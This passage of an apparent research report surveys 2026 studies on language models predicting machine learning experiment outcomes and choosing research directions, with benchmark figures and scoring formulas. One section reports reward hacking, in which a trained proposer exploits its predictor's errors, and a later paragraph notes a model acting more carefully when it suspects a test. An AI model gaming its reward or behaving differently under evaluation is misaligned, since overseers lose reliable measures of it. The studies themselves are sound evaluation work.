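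The prompt usually gives the model the baseline recipe, the compute budget, the method for measuring the result, and the proposed change, often as edited code. It may also include records of other experiments or the first part of the run's loss curve. It leaves out the outcome and anything that would reveal it, such as notes written after the run.

There are several ways to score the answers. The average error is the typical distance between the predicted gain and the measured one. Rank correlation compares the predicted order of the candidates with the true order. Regret is again the value lost by missing the best option. If a developer runs only the k candidates with the highest forecasts, then

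regret = best gain among all candidates − best gain among the k it ran

These scores can disagree. In this invented example, the gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte:

| Change | True gain | Forecast by model X | Forecast by model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.5 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 14 |

Model X has an average error of 1.3 and a rank correlation of 0.9, but it ranks B first. A developer that could run only one change and relied on X would choose B and do 6 worse than with A, the best change. This shortfall is called regret. Model Y has an average error of 10 and a rank correlation of 0, but its regret is zero because it ranks A first. Regret is the most relevant score for a developer that can test only a few candidates. To judge whether a test is worth its price, the developer also needs forecasts that are roughly right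 about the size of each effect.

### How much past records help

The largest test of this kind is *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from Amazon. A research world model is a language model that predicts what a proposed change would do in a given setting. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 2,653 records of experiments that had taken 171,862 GPU-hours and covered six settings in pretraining, two in post-training and one in serving a model faster. They mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and instead of retraining it, they put past records in its prompt.

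Without records, Claude's rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the measured rankings across five settings. With records from the same setting, the average rose to 0.77. Records from other settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five pretraining settings.

To measure regret, the gap between a method's choice and the best candidate, Wang and colleagues drew pools of 16 candidates and let each method choose three. Records from the same setting cut regret by an average of 58%, and records from other settings cut it by 52%. In one setting, which used a 100-million-parameter version of Ai2's OLMo 3, regret was 0.0132 bits per byte for random choice, 0.0028 for Claude without records and 0.0007 for Claude with them. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from Claude's prior knowledge. Retraining the baseline with new seeds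 changed its score by a standard deviation of 0.0054, so Claude's regret without records was about half the seed noise.

Wang and colleagues also tried nearest-neighbor regression, which predicts the median gain of the most similar changes on record. It did fairly well within a setting but poorly across settings. For example, it predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve Nanochat, a small open model, by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had mostly helped in other settings. But Nanochat's baseline recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Claude, without any records, predicted that it would be worse by 0.035. A predictor has to take the baseline into account as well as the change, because the same change can help one recipe and hurt another.

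The three scores disagreed on real data too:

| Setting | What improved or worsened | Average error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving speed | From nearest-neighbor regression to Claude, both with records | 13.18 to 1.34 tokens per second | 0.62 to 0.88 | 1.62 to 2.53, worse |
| OLMo 3, 190 million parameters | Claude, after adding records from other settings | 0.0079 to 0.0086, worse | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.0016 to 0.0006 |
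| Marin, 153 million parameters | Claude, after adding records from other settings | 0.0094 to 0.0082 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.00074 to 0.00079, slightly worse |

For the 100-million-parameter model, having records of past experiments mattered more than the choice of predictor. Across 13 language models, the best correlation without records was 0.62 and the worst with records was 0.64. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89. A lab that discards its failed experiments therefore loses useful information. Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6, compared with about $127 for one typical experiment.

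### Predicting the rest of a run

A model can also help decide which runs to continue. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models the settings, code and first 20% of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. They scored each forecast on a scale where 0 is as good as repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. On pretraining and fine-tuning losses, the best language model scored 0.66, little better than the 0.62 of a curve-fitting method that didn't use the settings or code. On reinforcement learning rewards, which are noisier, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13.

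The language models were most useful when the curve didn't yet show the effect of a change. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the visible part of the run. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the end of the visible part was right in 46% of pairs. Successive halving could drop the eventual winner in cases like this.

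Zhao and colleagues also replayed ten old pretraining sweeps, sets of runs that differed in settings such as the learning rate. When only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol favored was continued, its final loss was above the sweep's best by, on average, no more than 1% of the gap between the best and worst. Getting a similar result by continuing the early leaders would have required continuing a quarter to half of the runs. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, the forecasts were no better than following the early leaders. When one false alarm was allowed for every five healthy runs, no general monitor caught half of the runs that later failed.

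Across the language models, forecasting skill had a correlation of only 0.23 with the compute saved. A model whose forecasts are off by the same amount in the same direction for every run in a sweep gets a low skill score but still puts the runs in the right order.

### Choosing between two directions

An agent often makes important choices long before there is a number to predict. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Taste-Bench, which is built from 502 forks, or points in agents' earlier work where one direction turned out better than another. Of these, 390 come from software engineering and 112 from machine learning research. Some forks come from two attempts at the same task that diverged, and others from a single attempt in which the agent gave up on one approach and succeeded with another. The model being tested sees the work up to the fork and has to choose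 a direction.

In one research fork, an agent had to repair a language model whose embedding matrix was damaged. It could train the matrix while freezing everything else, or try multiplying it by different constants. Training reduced the validation loss to 7.4, while the best constant left it at 10.1.

Many models favor whichever option comes first, so Pan and colleagues asked every question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Guessing would score 25%. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Its lead over guessing is smaller when each presentation is counted separately, because it was right about 65% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time. It chose the worse option in both orders on 156 of the 502 questions, so many of its errors were consistent misjudgments rather than guesses.

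The models did much worse when the deciding evidence came later:

| When the right choice becomes clear | Questions | Average accuracy of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already visible | 158 | 62.3% |
| The visible evidence is enough if weighed together | 219 | 42.9% |
| After the next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
| After a completed check or further work | 69 | 21.0% |

For a flagship run, the decisive evidence arrives weeks after the choice, so the last row is the most relevant. It is also the least certain, because it covers only 69 questions. A language model that was given the right answers sorted the questions into these groups, and it may have put some questions in the last group partly because they were hard.

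More reasoning did not help the two models that Pan and colleagues tested at several reasoning settings. Between the lowest and highest settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 0.2 points and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 2.2 points, both within the margin of error. Luna's accuracy did rise from 43.8% to 54.5% on the research questions alone, but there were only 112 of them.

### Ideas, papers and programs

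Reasoning helped more in another test. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight data science competitions, then asked five models to predict the new scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would raise or lower the score. Its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the results, up from 35% at its lowest reasoning setting. Reasoning may help when a model can work out the result from the code it is given, but do little when the result depends on something nobody has observed yet.

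Under a simple statistical model, a predictor's top-ranked candidate achieves on average √R² of the best candidate's gain over the average candidate, where R² is that shared variation. For Opus 5.5, this is √0.49, or 70%. All five models underestimated large changes. On a similar task, *TasteVal* (2026) found that models' error was halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the error that noise makes unavoidable.

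An earlier paper, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), tested models on published results. Given a pair of competing methods from a conference paper, a model had to predict which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs, with a tool for finding related papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. That is 29 correct answers against 22, and 45 pairs are too few to show how large the advantage is.

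In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller predictor, with 4 billion parameters, on logs of about 497,000 programs that agents had written for 17 machine learning tasks. It predicts everything a program will print, including error messages and the final score. Its output matched the real one for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best untrained model. Much of this accuracy comes from predicting which programs will crash, since about half of the training programs did. Its predicted final score was within 5% of the real one in 78.1% of cases, but so was the prediction of a simple rule based on past scores for the same task in 55.2% of cases.

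An agent can use such a predictor to skip runs. Ko and colleagues ran an agent's program only if its predicted score was uncertain or would be a new best. Agents spent 30% to 40% less time on real runs and got broadly similar results.

### When a model learns to please the predictor

A predictor that does well on past proposals may fail on new ones, especially if an agent learns to propose whatever the predictor rates highly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their method, LM2LM, used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model to propose better training recipes. Testing 25,600 proposals with real runs would have cost over $16 million, so they rewarded the model mostly for gains predicted by another language model, which had 100 real results in its prompt.

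The danger comes from rewarding errors along with real gains. Write the prediction as

predicted gain = real gain + error

If the predictor's errors are independent of the real gains and vary as much as those gains do, on average half of the amount by which a predicted gain exceeds the average is error. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it also favors the kinds of proposal that the predictor overrates.

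This happened when the predictor's records stayed fixed. It ranked 72% of pairs of new proposals correctly early in training, but only 37% by step 128, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the predictor expected a clear gain from one optimizer change for Nanochat, but the change did real harm. As the share of Nanochat proposals that included it rose from 30% to 79% during training, the predictor ended up giving its highest ratings to some of the worst proposals.

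Lin and colleagues reduced the problem by periodically running the proposals that the predictor rated highest and adding the real results to its records. This worked better than testing randomly chosen proposals. The predictor's accuracy stayed at 61% or above, and the share of proposals with the bad optimizer change fell to 8%. The model trained this way, using 200 real runs, proposed changes that gained an average of 0.017 bits per byte on new tasks, compared with 0.0065 for the much larger GPT-6 Sol, but 39% of its proposals produced a worse model.

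The same problem could arise without reinforcement learning. If a developer's agents see the predictor's ratings and revise their proposals until the ratings improve, they too will find the predictor's mistakes. The developer would have to keep testing the predictor on current proposals, since a good score on last year's experiments is weak evidence that it will rate these accurately.

### What a good score proves

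A model may have already seen the results it is asked to predict. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by using papers that appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended and by restricting its search tool to older papers. They also tested it on unpublished ideas, where it scored 63.6%. The drop from 77% doesn't necessarily mean that answers had leaked, because the unpublished set was small and of a different kind. The Amazon results are less likely to have leaked, since they come from the researchers' own experiments.

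A predictor can also score well because its training data includes closely related experiments. One predictor in Zhao and colleagues' tests had a skill of 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep, and only 0.28 when it didn't. MLE-World's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 53.3% on three tasks absent from its training. In the Amazon study, nearest-neighbor regression alone reached a correlation of 0.78 on the 100-million-parameter model, which suggests that many of the test changes resembled ones already on record. Because a flagship run is always a new setting, a predictor's results in unfamiliar settings are the better guide to how well it would predict one.

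The results of these tests also depend on which experiments they include. Wen and colleagues could use only comparisons that researchers had chosen to publish. In half of their cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, whereas an engineer's proposals are all meant to help. Pan and colleagues kept only 11% of their candidate forks, dropping those on which reviewing models disagreed about the better direction even after seeing the outcome. Close calls are therefore rare in Taste-Bench, though they are common when a developer chooses between two good recipes.

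A wide range of candidates also makes ranking easier. If a predictor's correlation with real gains is ρ, and the spread of real gains shrinks to a fraction u while its errors stay the same size, the correlation becomes

ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

With ρ at 0.77 and u at one-third, the correlation is about 0.37. A developer that has already discarded the obviously bad ideas should expect a lower correlation than the published one.

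The hardest problem is the small size of the runs being predicted. The conventional pretraining models in the Amazon study had 100 million to 190 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Beam's active count. Even a perfect forecast of a run that small would give the developer no more information than the run itself. If the forecast has a correlation of 0.77 with the small result, and the small result has a correlation of 0.9 with the large result, the forecast's correlation with the large result is about 0.77 × 0.9, or 0.69, unless the model can also predict something about how the change behaves at scale. None of these studies tested whether models can do that.

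### Hiding the large run

A better test for flagship decisions would show the model the results from the lower tiers of a scaling ladder but hide a higher tier's result. For each change that a developer once considered, the model would see the baseline, the edited code, the losses at perhaps 0.5, 1.1 and 2.6 billion parameters, and the noise between seeds. It would then accept the change, reject it, or spend the compute that another test would actually require. The examiner would score the compute lost to wrong choices at the hidden size, and count bad changes accepted separately from good ones rejected.

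The developer should compare the model's choices with what the staff decided at the time, with a fitted scaling law, and with the rule of picking the winner at the largest visible tier. If the model can't beat that last rule, it adds nothing. The developer would also need results for changes it rejected, which it will have only if it audited some of its rejections.

Researchers could build a small public version of this test now. They could withhold the billion-parameter results from *DataDecide* and ask a model to predict which of two training corpora gave the better result. The score to beat would be 80%, the accuracy of predictions based on the paper's 150-million-parameter models. But the results have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them. The 300 pairs also come from only 25 corpora, so they provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials would.

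No published benchmark appears to match this design. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) comes close, because it trains agents on low-compute language model experiments and tests whether they can find good settings for high-compute ones. *SLDBench v2* scores agents on the scaling laws they produce, not on their choices between recipes. According to Zhao and colleagues, the agents produced less accurate laws when they had to choose the runs themselves than when they received all the results at once. Zhao and colleagues propose a benchmark in which an agent manages a set of runs on a fixed budget, and which separately counts the promising runs the agent stops by mistake.

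Even a developer with complete records could build this test only up to the top tier of its ladder. Above that tier, a model could forecast the loss of a whole flagship run, as Marin's team did for its own run. But an accurate forecast would not show that the model could identify which changes to leave out.

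## What evaluations of research agents measure, and why they stop short of large runs

An agent that chooses experiments must be able to predict their results, and must also decide which to run, in what order, and when to stop. Benchmarks that give agents real chips test some of these decisions, but most let an agent try many times and count only its best result.

### The best result within a budget

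*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent has 24 hours on one chip to make its predictions. The main score is the share of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal, which in the largest competitions means placing in the top 10%. The agent can check whether its file is valid as often as it likes, but it can't see its score. The most successful setup used AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its solution until time runs out or the model has made 500 versions.

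OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported a medal rate of 43.56% across all 75 competitions. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports 85.71%, but that is six medals in seven competitions chosen from the 22 least complex.

Retries raise these scores considerably. With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of them. The older GPT-4o needed six attempts to match what o1-preview did in one. Retries would have helped more if every competition had been equally hard, in which case eight attempts would have brought o1-preview to about 77%.

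Other tests work similarly. Kanke notes in *rTaste* (2026) that RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts, gives them a research task with a fixed metric and scores the result. In *AIM* (2026), agents can edit a program, run it, look at the score and try again, up to a maximum number of runs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) scored the best candidate found so far when a run reached a limit, and did the same for 53 runs that ended early because of errors.

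An agent can do well under such rules without knowing which idea deserves scarce compute. Suppose that the gains from possible changes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent with no judgment that tries 25 changes at random and keeps the best will gain 1.97 on average. An agent that can run only one of the 25 will gain

1.97 × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between its forecasts and the real gains. Even with perfect forecasts, it only equals the agent that tried everything.

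These benchmarks do test some judgment, because the agent has to choose which version to submit. AIDE sometimes chose badly, so GPT-4o's medal count occasionally fell as a run went on. Chan and colleagues also found that the agents, which ran on 2024 models, planned poorly around their computing resources. The agents started commands that overloaded the machine and rarely considered how long their code would take. GPT-4o did not seem to use a second chip when given one. Medal counts alone would hardly have revealed this poor planning.

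### Charging for each experiment

*TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research released in October 2026, measures how much compute an agent needs to reach a good result. Its eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, pretraining small language models and fine-tuning. The model being tested describes experiments and interprets the results. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the tested model gains no advantage from being better at programming. Each run has 40 hours of compute on one H100 chip and at most 120 hours in total.

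Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent and budgets. At least two worked on each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's score is its compute multiplier:

compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

for both to reach the same result. Because two runs seldom end level, the comparison uses the final result of the weaker one, and counts its whole budget as the compute it needed. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model gets there in 20, the multiplier is 2.

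The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, but its multiplier was almost the same on the seven it did. The comparison is fairly strict because it compares the model's average over six runs per task with the best of about three experts. Each model run cost $282, including chips, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Opus 5.5's final results were only 1.14 times as good as the experts', measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. That ratio is much smaller than its multiplier because progress slows late in a run, so a small lead in score can represent many hours of compute.

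Models have become much quicker at finding good solutions, but the solutions have improved more slowly. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions, and it found none with a structural component that was new to the literature.

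Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. This is a serious weakness when developing a flagship recipe, because a developer that doesn't measure noise will accept changes that do nothing.

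Some of these habits may be easy to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement.

In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric on four tasks, so the models had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had worked with the metric, so the lower figures probably understate how the models compare with people. The developer of a flagship model is somewhere between having the metric and lacking it. It can measure loss precisely, but as OpenAI found with Orion, it may have no good measure of how much customers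 will value the model.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately, using 1,173 experiments from 120 of the runs. Models read the description of an experiment and the earlier results from its run, then predicted the new validation score. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608, measured against the typical change between consecutive scores. The researchers retrained 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that noise alone accounts for an error of at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these figures, and on the current trend, models would close 90% of it around October 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier is growing, which suggests that models' recent gains come largely from something other than better forecasts.

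The compute multiplier, unlike a medal count, falls when an agent wastes time on bad ideas. But Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so an average experiment used only about 4% of the budget, and a failure left plenty of time to try something else.

### Do agents know which of their experiments matter?

Kanke tested the choice between experiments more directly. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Before any experiment ran, the models estimated each one's probability of passing a threshold they had set themselves, and ranked each set of five from most to least worth pursuing. A separate agent then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on one chip for each. In Taste-Bench, the models instead chose between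 directions that other agents had already explored.

Three language models judged the results, and two others checked for earlier work. Together they rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The experiment an agent ranked first was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, with the ranking ahead by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The top-ranked experiment was also sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick.

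The agents tended to list obvious experiments first and then rank their experiments in roughly the order they had listed them. They seem to have some sense of which experiments are worth running, but there is little evidence that deliberately ranking them adds to it.

The forecasts were somewhat better than guessing. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The agents averaged 0.192, while a forecast based only on how often experiments for the other papers passed averaged 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals did about as well as the agent that had designed them, so reading the code and literature had apparently not helped the agents' forecasts much.

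This is limited evidence against the agents' judgment. With seven papers, the interval is wide enough to include a useful advantage, and no human researchers ranked the experiments for comparison. Two of the three judges were among the models being tested. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank carefully. A developer needs to know how they would rank the experiments if they knew the last three would not run.

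### From 40 chip-hours to four million

The table compares these tests with Reflection's training runs. The figures for Beam's ladder assume the same number of tokens per parameter as the flagship.

| Run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| One experiment in Kanke's study | at most 0.75 |
| One attempt at an MLE-bench competition | 24 |
| One TasteVal run, with all its experiments | 40 |
| One test at 0.5 billion active parameters | about 1,500 |
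| One test at 6 billion active parameters | about 200,000 |
| Beam's pretraining | 3.2 million to 4.1 million |

Beam's pretraining took up to 100,000 times as many chip-hours as a whole TasteVal run, though the ratio is rough because the chips differ. Even one test at 0.5 billion parameters, the smallest size at which Reflection found much signal, would take nearly 40 times TasteVal's compute budget. These benchmarks therefore cover work at scales below the useful part of a scaling ladder.

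### What prevents a test at full scale

Cost is the most obvious obstacle to evaluating research agents on large runs. Opus 5.5's 42 runs in TasteVal cost about $12,000, while 42 pretraining runs at Beam's scale would cost $670 million to $1.6 billion.

Developers also make too few flagship runs for a good sample. TasteVal's interval is wide mainly because a model's multiplier can vary enormously between tasks, and the test has only eight tasks. A developer that made three flagship runs a year would need almost three years to collect eight. Meeting even a modest standard of reliability can take dozens or hundreds of trials, as calculated earlier.

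An agent's choices for a large run are also hard to evaluate because nobody sees how the alternative would have performed. Jaffe and Sherburn could compare a model with an expert because each did the whole task separately, but if an agent and the staff disagree about a flagship recipe, the developer trains only one version.

Smaller experiments would provide more cases, but developers keep most of those records secret. Reflection's ladder should have produced many accepted and rejected changes, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes only a few. Releasing the rest would help Reflection's competitors, and later models might learn the answers from the published records. Chan and colleagues found that an early GPT-4 model could reproduce several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset, although they saw no sign that familiarity with the competitions raised GPT-4o's scores. Jaffe and Sherburn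 keep their tasks private to avoid this problem, but then outsiders can't judge how closely the tasks resemble real research.

Results from large runs also arrive slowly. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes less than ten minutes, while Beam's training took nearly eight weeks. At the recent rate of progress, the best models' compute multiplier would grow by about 50% in that time, so the developer might have replaced the agent before the result arrived.

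The last obstacle, which would be the easiest to remove, is that most of these tests don't penalize expensive mistakes. In *AIM*, for example, a solution that fails or doesn't improve on the baseline scores zero, the same as making no change. The untested recipe in the earlier example, with a 60% chance of gaining 20 units and a 40% chance of losing 60, had an expected value of −12, but if losses count as zero, its expected score is +12. TasteVal's measure of final quality also counts anything below the weak starting solution as zero. A developer that picks its agent by such scores may choose one that takes gambles it should decline.

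### A small test with one final run

Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, letting it revise the plan after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison. To make this more like a decision about a flagship training run, the examiner could end each trial with one large run that the agent can't repeat.

With 40 chip-hours, for instance, the examiner might reserve 20 for the final run and limit each test to 1.3. The final run would then use about 15 times the compute of the largest test, the same ratio as between Beam's flagship and a run at the top tier of its ladder. The agent could launch the old recipe and score zero, or launch a new one and score its full gain or loss. To reduce the effect of luck on the score, the examiner could repeat the chosen run with several seeds without telling the agent.

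This would show whether an agent uses its tests on the changes that matter, checks for noise, stops testing in time and rejects a gamble with poor odds. It would also be cheap. At TasteVal's rate of $2.50 per chip-hour, one trial would cost $100 in computing before any repeats, and 175 trials would cost $17,500.

A small-scale evaluation would not show whether the agent knows which changes stop working at billions of parameters, or how it would deal with faults that appear only on thousands of chips. The agent might also be more careful than it would be in ordinary work because it suspects a test. In about half of 16 TasteVal runs that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, Fable 5.1 mentioned a grader or verifier, and it often took the stricter reading of the rules to avoid disqualification.

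### Old results and sealed forecasts

A developer could also use its archive for the hidden-tier test described earlier. This is the best available way to test what an agent knows about scale, because the hidden runs can be thousands of times larger than anything in TasteVal. Outside evaluators could run the test on the developer's own systems to keep the records secret. They should use experiments that finished after the model's training data ended, since a developer's models may have learned from its internal documents.

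But an archive contains only the experiments that people chose to run, so an agent could show that it reads evidence well without showing that it would have collected the right evidence. The test also can't cover anything beyond the top tier of the ladder.

A third possibility is to log an agent's forecasts beside human decisions as they happen. Before each test on the ladder, the agent would record whether it would accept the change and how likely it thinks the change is to pass. The staff would decide without seeing the agent's answers, because otherwise the log would partly measure how persuasive the agent is. The test results wouldn't exist yet, so the agent could not have memorized them.

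Kanke's results suggest that the developer, rather than the model, should set the threshold for success, for example a compute efficiency above 1.05. When models set their own thresholds, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol chose strict ones and passed 25% of their sound experiments, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 passed 52%.

Most of what a developer could learn from such a log would come from disagreements between the agent and the staff. If they differed on 20 of 200 changes, the developer could run all 20 at the next tier, including those the staff had rejected. Even if the agent were right on 14 of them, random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The developer would probably need several hundred decisions to say with confidence whose judgment was better.

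Developers could start such logs now, while people still make the decisions. Kanke cites a METR assessment from early 2026 that found no evidence of agents setting research agendas or making budget decisions at any of four leading AI companies. A log of flagship runs would gain only a few entries a year, though, and recipes the agent preferred but the staff rejected would still never be run.
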